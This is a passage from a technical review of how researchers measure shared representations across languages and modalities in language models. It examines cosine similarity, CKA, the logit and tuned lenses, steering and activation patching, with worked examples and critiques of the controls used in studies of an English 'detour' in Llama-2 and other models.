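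The Euclidean distance between the two averages also rose with depth, which Xiang and colleagues interpret as a growing difference in magnitude. But distance can grow even if the two vectors remain equal in length. Two vectors of length 10 with a cosine of 0.5 are 10 apart. If both grow to length 50, they are about 22 apart even if their cosine rises to 0.9. Hidden states tend to get longer with depth, which could by itself explain the rise in distance.

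Models with a higher average cosine had a smaller gap in accuracy between spoken and written questions. For models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that makes only limited changes to the weights, the cosine explained 75% of the variation in the gap. But the data points are checkpoints from different stages of training, and longer training could raise the similarity and improve the answers without one causing the other. For models with all weights retrained, the cosine explained only 39% of the variation.

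The cosine between speech and text can also fall with depth. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) reports this for Phi-4-MM and suggests that small differences accumulate from layer to layer. Neither this curve nor those of Xiang and colleagues includes a baseline from mismatched recordings, so a change in the shared vector could explain part of both results.

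Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, matched the frames of each recording to the tokens of its transcript, in order, and computed CKA over the matched positions. In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, CKA was highest in the middle layers, where it rose by 0.09 to 0.13 more than in a baseline with shuffled text positions. In Qwen2-Audio the alignment was weak. Even where CKA was high, speech and text could still occupy different regions of the hidden-state space.

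The best evidence that hidden states of text lie close to those of other kinds of input comes from a study of speech, *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026). The researchers used models trained on sequences that switch between spoken and written words, but never on transcribing speech. At each layer, they averaged each test word's hidden states over many written contexts, a variant of the method that *LatentLens* (2026) introduced for image tokens. They then ranked the words by the cosine similarity between these averages and each hidden state from a speech recording. In one model based on Llama-3.2-3B, the spoken word was among the top ten for 68% of words in short synthetic prompts and 40% in natural speech.

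These figures come from a lenient rule, which counts a word as found if it reaches the top ten at any layer and any point in the recording. But Sternberg and colleagues applied the same rule to other words of similar frequency, and those scored much lower. A general gap between speech and text can't produce this result, because the competing candidates are all text. The result doesn't rule out such a gap, though, because the test never compares written words with other recordings.

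The correspondence depended on how the model was trained. Sternberg and colleagues used the logit lens to identify the words and recovered 49% of them in a model that started from a trained language model and had mixed sequences as a third of its training data. The figure was 4% without the mixed sequences and 2% without starting from a trained language model. It was only 3% when mixed sequences made up five sixths of the data.

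## What does it show when a hidden state is close to a particular word?

Researchers also compare hidden states with the vectors of individual words, mostly through the logit lens. The best-known result is that multilingual models pass through English before answering in another language. The interpretation of this result depends on what "close" means, and the logit lens does not measure closeness by angle.

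### How the logit lens works

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, explain it by writing the model's output in terms of an intermediate state $h_\ell$. The later layers add their updates $\Delta_k$ to this state. The model then normalises the sum and multiplies it by $U$, the matrix of unembedding vectors:

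$$\text{scores} = U\,\text{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell}\Delta_k\Big).$$

The logit lens leaves out the later updates:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

The logit lens runs the model's usual output step, including the final normalisation, on an intermediate state. The result is what the model would predict if all the later layers did nothing. The lens ranks the whole vocabulary for any state, including one that has nothing to do with any word.

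The normalisation matters because softmax responds to the size of the differences between scores. Without it, a state twice as long would double every difference. Doubling a difference from 0.75 to 1.5, for example, makes one token 4.5 times as likely as another instead of 2.1 times. Hidden states tend to get longer with depth, so the probabilities would become more extreme in later layers even if the states never changed direction. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, give a formula without normalisation and count a language as present only above a probability of 0.1. If they also skipped normalisation in practice, some languages may pass the threshold in later layers just because the states are longer.

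### Dot products and angles

The score of token $y$ depends on the length of its unembedding vector as well as on the angle:

$$h\cdot u_y = \lVert h\rVert\,\lVert u_y\rVert\cos(h,u_y).$$

Suppose the state has length 10. Token A has a cosine of 0.30 with it and an unembedding vector of length 1.0, so it scores 3.0. Token B has a cosine of 0.25 and a vector of length 1.5, so it scores 3.75. The logit lens therefore gives B about twice the probability of A, although A is closer in angle.

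Token vectors in real models differ enough in length to affect the scores substantially. To get the same score in the largest Llama-2 model, a token whose vector length is one standard deviation below average needs a cosine 1.36 times as high as a token one standard deviation above average. Length also varies with how common a token is, but the pattern differs between models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) shows that in OLMo-1B, early in training, length rises with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then falls. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, tokens that the model rarely generates tend to have longer vectors.

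In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu and colleagues compare the hidden states of two inputs by cosine similarity, but compare a hidden state with a word by dot product.

The logit lens can give a token a probability close to 1 even when the hidden state points mostly in other directions. In the largest Llama-2 model, normalised states have a length of about 90 before the learned gains are applied. Ignoring those gains, a token whose vector has the average length of 1.52 gets a logit of about 138 times its cosine with the state. If the other 32,000 or so tokens all had a cosine of 0, that token would reach a probability of 50% at a cosine of just 0.075, an angle of about 86 degrees. If two such tokens' cosines differed by 0.05, one would be nearly a thousand times as likely as the other.

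### The English detour in Llama-2

The claim that language models pass through English comes from Wendler and colleagues' study of Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. In their translation task, a prompt lists four French, German or Russian words with their Chinese translations, then gives another word for the model to translate. On average over 353 such prompts, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English equivalent had a noticeable probability in the first half of the network. The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese word's probability overtook it near the end. The prompts did not contain the English word, so the model could not have copied it.

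In the 80-layer model, they also tracked how concentrated the predictions were and how much of each state affected the token scores:

| Layers | Entropy of the prediction | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | Neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy would be 15 bits if all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, and 1 bit if the choice were evenly split between two. Token energy is the root-mean-square cosine between the state and all the unembedding vectors, divided by the root-mean-square cosine among the unembedding vectors themselves.

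In the network's middle layers, predictions are confident but token energy is low. Wendler and colleagues conclude that the hidden states there represent concepts, along with context and the target language, and that most of this information doesn't immediately affect token scores. English words score highest because the concept vectors lie slightly closer to them than to words in other languages. On this view, the model does not first write the answer in English and then translate it.

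The tokeniser may partly explain the English lead. When the model had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English versions rose together, whereas in most other languages the probability of the English version rose first. Every Chinese word in the experiment was a single token, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German ones and 13% of the Russian ones. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is smaller when a language has tokens of its own.

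### Ordinary text and other dominant languages

Wu and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with ordinary text. They gave Llama-3 the beginnings of 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia and compared how likely the next Chinese token and the first token of its English translation were at each layer. In the early layers, neither was more likely than chance. From about layer 17 until layer 31 of 32, the English token was clearly more likely than the Chinese one.

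The higher-scoring token in such a comparison can still be very improbable. Suppose the English token has a probability of 0.1% and the Chinese one 0.001%. English is 100 times as likely, but other tokens have about 99.9% of the probability, and the state is not close to either word in any useful sense. Wu and colleagues plot log probabilities, which show the ratio between two tokens clearly but make their absolute probabilities easy to overlook. They also plot the probability each token would have if all were equally likely, but in a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens this is only 0.0008%, so a very improbable token can still exceed it. Rescaling the two tokens' probabilities to add up to 1 would hide the problem, since English would score 99%. A study should also report the rank or absolute probability of the higher-scoring token.

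Wu and colleagues' second test avoids this problem by using the entire vocabulary. For each token $w$, they estimated from a large web collection how likely it is to belong to each language $z$, then weighted these estimates by the logit lens probabilities:

$$p(z\mid h) \propto \sum_w p(z\mid w)\,p(w\mid h).$$

They applied this to 10,000 English and Chinese sentences. In the models trained mostly on English, Chinese text produced mainly English tokens in the intermediate layers and Chinese ones only at the end. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, the pattern reversed, and English text produced mainly Chinese tokens in those layers. The intermediate layers therefore favour the dominant training language, whether or not it is English.

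The logit lens showed no dominant language in BLOOM's intermediate layers, where the top tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. This could mean that a model with balanced training data has no dominant internal language. But Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens works badly on BLOOM. In more than half of its layers, the top token was often the input token. The logit lens result is therefore weak evidence that BLOOM lacks a dominant internal language. BLOOM's hidden states were still closer together for translations than for unrelated sentences in the cosine test, so inputs can have similar states even when the logit lens shows no readable word.

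### Numbers, code, grammatical roles and colours

Wu and colleagues also used the logit lens on sums with a missing number, such as "8=5+". The numeral and the English number word had similar probabilities until about layer 25, after which the numeral dominated. English was not clearly ahead here, although it had been for Chinese text.

One test on code used 6,923 commas in Python lists. In the middle layers, Llama-2 gave the word "and" a higher probability than the actual next token, as if it were continuing a list in English. The words "or" and "not" scored lower than "and". However, "and" often follows a comma in English text whether or not the model has recognised a list, and it is more common than "or" or "not". Commas elsewhere in a program would be a better control. In another test, with 540 function arguments, the state just before an argument first favoured the argument's name in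 the function's definition, such as "start" or "end", and only later the expression in the program. This is harder to explain by word frequency, because the expected name changes from one function to another.

The test of grammatical roles shows how much a word's average probability can affect which word ranks highest. Wu and colleagues took states from just before a person's name and checked whether Llama-3 gave the highest probability to the word for that person's role ("agent", "recipient" or "theme"). "Agent" ranked highest almost everywhere, even before the names of recipients and themes. After they subtracted each word's average probability at the same layer, the correct role ranked highest for all three groups.

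Suppose that before a recipient's name, "agent" has a probability of 0.6% and "recipient" 0.3%, while their averages over all names are 0.7% and 0.2%. Subtracting the averages leaves "agent" at −0.1 percentage points and "recipient" at +0.1, although "agent" is still twice as likely. The corrected result therefore shows that the role moves the state in the right direction, but not that the state is closer to the correct word than to the others. Llama-2 did not show the pattern even after the correction.

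The colour test is stricter because the correct word must score higher than every other token in the vocabulary. Wu and colleagues gave LLaVA plain red, green, blue and black pictures and applied the logit lens to 2,304 image patches. In some intermediate layers, the top token was the name of the colour for more than 20% of patches. This would almost never happen by chance, though most patches still had a different top token. LLaVA generates only text, so it has no next token to predict at a patch in the middle of a picture. The colour word is therefore more likely to reflect what the patch shows than what comes next.

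### The tuned lens and its opposite error

The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in an intermediate layer as at the output. Belrose and colleagues tested this by comparing each token's average probability under the lens with its average probability in the model's final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. Roughly speaking, the lens gave the tokens the model ends up predicting 16 to 32 times too little probability. For comparison, the outputs of two Pythia models of very different sizes differed by only 0.0068 bits.

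One cause is that later layers add updates that do not average to zero, so leaving them out shifts every state. Another is that states vary along different directions at different depths. According to *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the directions that carry the prediction turn towards the unembedding vectors in the last group of layers.

The tuned lens corrects for both causes with a trained matrix $A_\ell$ and a trained vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

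$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the lens matches the model's final output as closely as possible. Belrose and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the bias and made the predictions more accurate.

But the tuned lens's training can also hide a real detour through English. Suppose a state gives "flower" a raw score of 8 and the Chinese word for flower a score of 6. Another component of the state marks the output language as Chinese, though the model may not use it until much later. The tuned lens can learn that this component predicts Chinese output and add 5 points to the score of every Chinese token. The Chinese word then scores 11 and beats "flower", although nothing in the model has changed. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for this reason.

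*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, by Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, measures how much this choice matters. The study applied three methods to the same hidden states, using 882 exam questions in ten non-English languages. Two generated short continuations from intermediate layers, one with the raw logit lens and the other with the tuned lens, and a language classifier then identified the language of each continuation. The third, a geometric method, fitted a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the states of each language at each layer and calculated which distribution a new state most likely belonged to.

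The raw logit lens gave much more English than the other two methods, which tended to give the language of the question. The gap between the raw lens and the geometric method was especially large in the third quarter of the layers in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. In OLMo-2 and Apertus, the two models for which the researchers had checkpoints from throughout training, the geometric method and the logit lens rarely gave the same language at any stage of training.

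None of the three methods can show which language the model "really" uses. The geometric method is trained on states labelled with the input language, so it is good at detecting traces of the input. The tuned lens is trained to predict the output. The raw lens has no training and measures which words can already be read from the state, but its errors include a general bias towards certain tokens.

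### Models with more balanced training

If the English lead comes from the training data, it should shrink in models with more varied data. Schut and colleagues tested this on open-ended text. They had four models write 720 sentences and checked whether an English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens output at any layer. For Mandarin, one appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Aya-23 was trained on 23 languages, the most of the four.

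The ranking supports the explanation, but the percentages are probably too high. For each word, GPT-4o received a list of English words taken from the intermediate layers and picked the best match, with close synonyms accepted. A long list is more likely to contain a match by chance, particularly if it includes other words on the same topic. Schut and colleagues checked 100 of these judgements by hand, but this does not measure how often chance matches occur. Pairing each word with the list from a different word in the same sentence would measure that.

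Trinley and colleagues used short translation prompts covering 13 languages to compare Aya-23-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and a version of Llama-2 with further training on Chinese. In Llama-3.1, English dominated most layers when the model translated from English to Chinese. In Aya-23, several languages had noticeable probabilities between layers 20 and 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. In the Chinese version of Llama-2, Chinese dominated most layers.

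English and Chinese could dominate in this example simply because they are the source and target languages. The Japanese result is also uncertain because Japanese and Chinese share many characters. For this reason, *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), which applies the logit lens to models that reason in Japanese, does not try to separate Chinese from Japanese tokens. However, Trinley and colleagues found that English was still the strongest language in Aya-23 across all their translation tasks. More balanced training seems to add other languages to the intermediate layers without removing English's lead.

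Other models differ more. *Getting More from Less* (2024) found no English in the intermediate layers of Qwen1.5. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026), an audio model received only English recordings and prompts, yet 38.5% of the top words read from its middle layers were Chinese and 52.6% were English. The reasoning that leads people to say Llama-2 thinks in English would imply that this model thinks partly in Chinese about English recordings.

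### What can raise a word's score

A word can score highly for several reasons, and each calls for a different control.

| What the closeness may reflect | A control |
|---|---|
| A concept in the input | Change the concept but keep the template, and check that the word's score falls |
| The coming token | Keep the content but ask for a different continuation, such as a flower's colour instead of its name |
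| A frequent token's head start | Subtract the token's average score at that layer over unrelated inputs |
| A direction shared by one language's tokens | Compare the word with unrelated words of the same language and similar frequency |
| The first piece of a longer word | Use words that are single tokens, or score the whole word |

Frequent tokens have the largest advantage in the early layers, where, according to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), the ten most frequent tokens make up most of the top guesses. Rarer words that fit the context replace them in later layers. Part of this advantage comes from the output step. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) found that the unembedding vectors share a common direction that encodes how often the model predicts each token. Any state with a component in that direction raises the scores of all frequent tokens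 together. GPT-2 also adds a fixed vector after the final normalisation, which raises or lowers each token's score by an amount that doesn't depend on the input.

A head start could produce an English lead even if the concept were equally close to both languages. Suppose the concept of a flower adds 6 points to the English word and 6 to the Chinese one, and a component present in every state adds 2 points to English words. "Flower" then becomes 7.4 times as likely as its Chinese equivalent. Subtracting each token's average score gives a tie. If $x$ is the normalised state and $\bar x$ the average over many inputs, this correction is the same as centring the states, because

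$$(x-\bar x)\cdot u_y = x\cdot u_y - \bar x\cdot u_y.$$

The correction cannot remove a preference for English that appears only with certain inputs, such as translation prompts. Wendler and colleagues' plots suggest that this preference exists, because the intermediate states move towards a cluster of English tokens, not just the correct answer. Comparing "flower" with unrelated English words under the same prompt would separate a general preference for English from closeness to "flower" in particular.

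The logit lens scores one token at a time, and a token may be only the first piece of a word. The piece "fl" can begin "flower", "flag" or "flat", so its probability cannot be assigned to any one of them. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* adds up the probabilities of all tokens that can begin a word. This avoids underestimating a word's probability because of how the tokeniser splits it, but can also count predictions of other words. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, each read at the same layer. This identifies the whole answer, but each extra token usually lowers the product, so the answers being compared should have similar numbers of tokens. For running text, *LinguaMap* joins the pieces back into words before identifying their language.

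### Angles as codes for the next token

In late layers, the angle between two hidden states also depends heavily on the words the model is about to predict. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, took states from the fourth-to-last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At each layer, they measured the angle between every two states and how much the model's final predictions at those positions differed. In early layers, the angle was unrelated to the difference in predictions. In roughly the last third of the network, pairs of states with smaller angles had more similar predictions. Ordinary distance did not show this relationship, because it also depends on the states' lengths.

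They also changed angle and length separately, using prompts such as "Two months from March is". Turning the last token's state to the average direction for another month, while keeping its length, shifted the model's preference to that month, but only in the late layers. Changing only the length had almost no effect.

Haim and McNamee suggest that a hidden state's direction determines which token scores highest, while its length determines how confident the prediction is. The claim about length does not fit the three models they tested, which all normalise the final state before computing the scores, so its length has no effect on the prediction. In earlier layers, length can still affect the prediction indirectly, because a later update changes the direction of a long state less than that of a short one.

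This result supports the usual explanation for why the cosine between translations falls in late layers, which is that their states have to separate because the next tokens are in different languages. It also means a high cosine in late layers is poor evidence of shared meaning, since two unrelated passages may just have the same likely next word.

### Does the model think in English?

Schut and colleagues conclude that multilingual models make their key decisions in a space closest to English. For models trained mostly on English, the logit lens results support a limited version of this. Intermediate states often favour the right English word before later states favour the right word in the output language. Wendler and colleagues found this both in confident predictions and in comparisons between two candidates. A general preference for frequent tokens cannot explain why the lens produces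 "flower" in particular when the input is the French word for flower.

The same results would appear if the model worked with concepts that belong to no language, so they don't show that it is "thinking in English" in the sense of forming English words or sentences and working with those. The logit lens can describe a state only by naming tokens. If the model has learned to connect a concept most strongly with its English word, that word will be the first one readable, even if no later layer uses it. The reversal in Baichuan-2 fits this explanation, since its concepts would be connected most strongly with Chinese words. So does the finding that one concept in the audio model can appear in several languages at once, as the word for music did in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian.

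Schut and colleagues' results are also evidence against the idea that models compose a sentence in English and then translate it. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Llama-3.1 and Aya-23, prepositions and articles seldom did. A full English sentence would need those words too. The evidence is not conclusive, because a model might choose content words in English and add the output language's grammar directly.

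A better test would use words that are ambiguous in English but not in the input language. French, for example, has different words for a river bank and a financial bank. Suppose a model is translating the French word for a river bank into Chinese. If it works with the English word "bank", the Chinese word for a financial bank should become more likely in the intermediate layers. If it works with the concept, only the Chinese word for a riverside should become more likely. The first result would be evidence that the model uses English words as an intermediate step, which a high score for "bank" alone cannot provide.

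Even then, the logit lens would show only that English words can be read from the hidden states, and those words may have no influence on the output. Interventions can test that influence. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) copied hidden states from one run of a model into another and found evidence of an English default.

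## Does the model use the similarity that these measures find?

A similarity score depends on every coordinate of a hidden state, but the later layers may use only a few of them. Suppose a state has two coordinates and the later layers use only the second. If an English sentence has the state (3, 1) and a Chinese one has (3, −1), their cosine is 0.8, yet the later layers use opposite values. The states (5, 1) and (−5, 1) have a cosine of −0.92, yet the later layers use the same value for both. Timkey and van Schijndel found that, in real models, the coordinates that dominated the cosine did not have the largest effect on the predictions.

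To find out whether a model uses a similarity, researchers change its hidden states while it runs and measure what happens to the output.

### Steering and activation patching

Steering adds a vector $v$ to a hidden state:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector is often the difference between two hidden states or two unembedding vectors, such as those for "good" and "bad". If English and Spanish text share a space, a vector built from English words should affect Spanish text in the same way as one built from Spanish words.

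Activation patching uses two runs of the model, one on a source input and one on a target input. At some layer $\ell$, the researcher overwrites a state in the target run with the corresponding state from the source run,

$$h_\ell(\text{target}) \leftarrow h_\ell(\text{source}),$$

and lets the target run continue. If the output moves towards what the source input called for, the copied state contained information that the later layers can use. Repeating this at each layer shows where that information becomes available.

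Neither method is conclusive by itself. Gao (2026) points out in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* that the same steering vector can work on one input and fail on another. A large enough vector will also disturb the output whatever its direction, so a study needs to test unrelated vectors for comparison. A successful intervention shows that later layers can respond to a piece of information, but not that they depend on it when there is no intervention.

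### Steering with English words

Wu and colleagues used steering to test whether the semantic hub affects what models write. In their test of sentiment, Llama-3 continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. They ran the words "Good" and "Bad" through the model and took the difference between the two hidden states at layer 17. They multiplied this difference by 5 and added it at the same layer near the start of each text. They did the same with the Spanish and Chinese words for "good" and "bad". A classifier scored the sentiment of the continuations, giving higher scores to more positive text.

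| Text | Steering words | Steered to negative | Not steered | Steered to positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Spanish | 0.125 | 0.143 | 0.175 |
| Spanish | English | 0.139 | 0.143 | 0.159 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 0.152 | 0.178 | 0.153 |
| Chinese | English | 0.161 | 0.178 | 0.179 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that English words steer about as well as words in the language of the text. The English words moved the score in the intended direction every time, but by only 0.001 to 0.017. Each score is an average over ten random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.04. If the runs are independent, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.01, so none of the four English effects is clearly different from zero. The Chinese words for positive steering made the text more negative. In Llama-3, the two languages may steer equally well because neither has much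 effect.

Llama-2 gave one much clearer result. Negative steering with English words lowered the score for Spanish text from 0.144 to 0.097, while steering with Spanish words barely changed it, to 0.143. Steering with English words can therefore affect Spanish output, but this result does not fit the prediction that the two languages' words have interchangeable hidden states.

The steering vector came from hidden states because one built from the unembedding vectors of "good" and "bad" could raise the scores of positive Spanish words directly at the output, even if English and Spanish shared nothing in the middle layers. This is possible because the difference between those two unembedding vectors may resemble the difference between the vectors of their Spanish equivalents.

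Wu and colleagues tried to make the model write 2 instead of 3 in sums such as "4=1+3", and then complete the sum with "+1". They did this by steering at the plus sign with states that predict English number words. At the best strength, this worked for more than 90% of 846 sums. They argue that the added "+1" shows a change in the model's reasoning. But once the model has written "4=1+2", that text is part of its input, and "+1" is a sensible continuation whether or not steering produced the 2. Typing the 2 into the prompt would show how often the model adds "+1" without any steering. They also steered at a late layer, 25 in Llama-3 and 30 in Llama-2, so the steering may have acted on the choice of the next token more than on a shared middle space.

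The test on code used layer 17 of Llama-2 and Python's `range` function, which accepts either an end value alone or a start value and an end value. In 159 calls that had only an end value, Wu and colleagues added the difference between the unembedding vectors of "start" and "end" at the opening bracket. At the best steering strength, the model wrote a starting value of 0 in 67% of cases. This is harder to explain as the vector directly making the word "start" more likely, because the model writes 0 instead. But 0 is a common first argument, so a general disturbance might also produce it. Steering with two unrelated words would help rule that out.

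The colour test had the best control. Wu and colleagues showed the Chameleon model pictures with a different colour in each half. They replaced the states of one colour's patches with the unembedding vector of a new colour's name minus that of the old one, for example to change red to green in a red and blue picture. If this merely made "green" a more likely answer, the model might give it for both halves. They therefore counted a success only if the model named both the new colour and the unchanged one. In the best layer, it did so in more than 80% of 48 cases.

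This shows that Chameleon's later layers can read an English word's vector at a picture position as a colour. It does not show that the picture's own states represent colour in the same form, because the researchers replaced those states at the chosen layer and every later one. Serra and colleagues found that Chameleon's picture and text states are nearly at right angles throughout the network. Under the logit lens, Chameleon's patches also scored higher for their own object label than for a random one in only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant. The later layers can evidently use word vectors at picture positions even though the two kinds of state are far apart.

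Wu and colleagues also played animal sounds to SALMONN and asked it whether each animal was a mammal. Steering from the animal's name towards a non-mammal's name made "yes" less likely, and steering the other way made it more likely. As with the code, the model had to do more than repeat the steering word.

### Changing the language without changing the concept

Steering with English words tests whether a direction has the same effect in two languages, and activation patching can also test whether a model handles the language and the concept separately. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B pairs of translation prompts, with five examples in each prompt. In one pair, the source prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the target prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They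 copied the last token's state from the source run into the target run, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts.

| Layer of the copied state | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

Copying the last token's state at layers 12 to 16 changes the language of the answer but not the concept. At these layers, the state contains the output language, but the model has not yet moved the concept there from the position of the word it is translating. From about layer 17, the state contains both.

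The order of these two steps may depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues mention a parallel study of factual questions in which the model determined the concept before the language. Their own result could mean that the model represents "book" in a form that belongs to no language, or that it represents the German word for "book" and then applies a procedure for translating German into Italian.

To decide between these, they averaged the states of the word for "book" from prompts in several languages and inserted the average into the prompt that translates "lemon" from French to Chinese. They expected an average of language-specific concepts to be an incoherent mixture that the model could not use. Instead, the model produced the Chinese for "book", and it translated better with the average than with states from a single language. The result also held for six other models, including Llama-3-8B,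 Qwen1.5-7B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. In another experiment, a model could write a definition of the concept from the averaged state.

This is good evidence that the later layers treat the different languages' versions of a concept alike. It does not show that those versions are close together. Suppose the states for "book" in five languages are $v_1, \dots, v_5$, all at right angles to one another, and the later layers respond to each by adding the same amount $s$ to the score of the Chinese word. If the response $f$ is linear, then

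$$f\!\left(\frac{v_1+\dots+v_5}{5}\right) = \frac{f(v_1)+\dots+f(v_5)}{5} = s.$$

The average works exactly as well as any single state, although the cosine between states from any two languages is 0. Averaging would also cancel some noise and resolve ambiguities, because a word with two meanings in one language often has only one in another. These effects could explain why translation improved under either arrangement.

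Evidence that the model uses a shared space requires both cosine and patching results. The cosine measures whether the states of two translations point the same way, and patching tests whether the later layers respond to them in the same way.

### States from unrelated sentences

A successful patch can mislead in the same way as a high cosine, because the copied state contains more than the sentence's meaning. Qian and Scherrer tested for this with texts that a model translates well from, for example, Hindi to English but badly from Kashmiri to Chinese. Their main model was the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B. They copied the last-token state of the successful run into the failing run and compared this with three controls: the state from a successful run on an unrelated text, the average state over all successful runs, and a steering vector from the average failing state to the average successful one.

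For six pairs of translation directions in which the successful run translates into English, they measured how much closer the output came to the correct English translation. They used chrF++, which scores the overlap in characters and words between two texts from 0 to 100.

| What the researchers inserted | Gain at layer 15 | Gain at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| State from the same text | 8.0 | 28.5 |
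| State from an unrelated text | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Average state | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Steering vector | 6.7 | 29.4 |

The state from an unrelated text worked as well as the one from the same text. All the improvement at these layers came from switching the output to English, after which the model translated the text already in its prompt. Someone who copied only the matching states would have seen a 28.5-point gain and might have concluded that the sentence's meaning had passed from one run to the other.

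Meaning began to matter one layer later, at layer 17, where the matching state gave a gain of 36.1 points and the unrelated state gave 31.8. The difference was clearer in tests where both runs translated into the same language, so the output language could not switch. In those tests, the matching state's advantage grew from 0.43 points at layer 16 to 4.43 at layer 17, and the unrelated state made the translations worse.

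Qian and Scherrer found the same pattern in Belebele, a four-choice reading test. They used 943 cases that the model tended to get wrong in one language and right in another. Without patching, accuracy was 10%. With the matching state, it rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, but with an unrelated state it levelled off at 26%.

Patching from an unrelated question still raised accuracy from 10% to 26%, although such a question cannot supply the right answer. This happened because the researchers had selected cases with wrong answers, so anything that makes the model choose at random raises its accuracy to about 25%. Patching therefore needs mismatched controls, just as cosine similarity does. For both methods, the evidence of shared meaning is the difference between matched and mismatched inputs, measured at the same layer.

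In the reading experiment, the patch replaces the state just before the model answers, so at layer 17 that state may contain little more than the letter of the correct option. This would also explain the result for unrelated questions, since about a quarter of them have the same correct letter. An unrelated question with the same correct letter would be a useful control. If it worked as well as the matching question, the patch would be transferring the answer and not an understanding of the passage. The translation results are less open to this objection because a translation has no single letter to copy.

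Qian and Scherrer interpret the switch at layers 15 and 16 as an English default that the model sets before it brings in the content. The copied states all came from prompts that asked for English, so the switch by itself shows only that the states contain the output language. Their better evidence is that for most other languages, the switch usually came at layers 22 to 24 and affected fewer outputs, for example 44% for Khmer and Chinese and 8% for Ukrainian and Russian.

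They also show that information can be present in a state without its presence there having much effect on the output. They used a sparse autoencoder, which describes each state as a combination of a few learned features. At layers 24 and 25, 50 features captured 91% to 95% of the difference between closely related languages such as Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish. Yet replacing the whole state at that position changed the output language in only 6% or 7% of cases, compared with 0% to 3% without the replacement. The model may by then have stored its choice of language at other positions. By contrast, the English switch had a large effect, but the features they selected could not reproduce it.

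The order was the same in two other models. The switch to English came at layer 18 in Qwen3.5-9B and layer 13 in Llama-3.1-8B, and content followed one layer later in each. In Llama the change built up gradually over layers 10 to 13, and the matching state already had a small advantage when the switch to English happened, so the one-layer gap is less certain than the order. Because these experiments replace one state at one position, they cannot show where the model computes the information or whether other positions already contain it.

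### Two copies of English

All these interventions take a finished model. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, instead trained models from scratch to find out when a fact learned in one language becomes available in another. They invented 2,048 facts, such as that Arqous is a spice made from celery stalks, and inserted texts about each fact into the training data 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times per language. They then fitted the model's accuracy on questions in language A to the number of times it had seen each fact in languages A and B:

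$$\text{accuracy}_A = \text{constant} + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B.$$

The transfer score is $100 \times \beta_B/\beta_A$, averaged over both directions. A score of 100% means that reading a fact in the other language helps as much as reading it in the language of the question. For English and Arabic, the score was 0.9% in a model with 360 million parameters and 5.9% in one with 7 billion.

Arabic differs from English in many ways, so they also trained models on two copies of English. The copies had the same words, grammar and token boundaries, but each had its own set of token numbers. If "dog" was token 500 in one copy, it had a different number and a separate embedding in the other. The transfer score was −2.6%, which is not distinguishable from zero given the uncertainty. A 7-billion-parameter model did no better.

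Gaber and colleagues then compared the embeddings of the two copies, after centring each copy separately and correcting for chance. The table includes two models that did share knowledge between the copies. One was trained on many texts that mixed words from both copies, and the other started training with identical embeddings for corresponding tokens.

| Model (360 million parameters) | Transfer | Matched cosine | CKA | Mutual nearest neighbours | Cosine after a linear map |
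|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −2.6% | 0.012 | 0.682 | 0.654 | 0.560 |
| Mixed texts | 71.8% | 0.691 | 0.841 | 0.740 | 0.755 |
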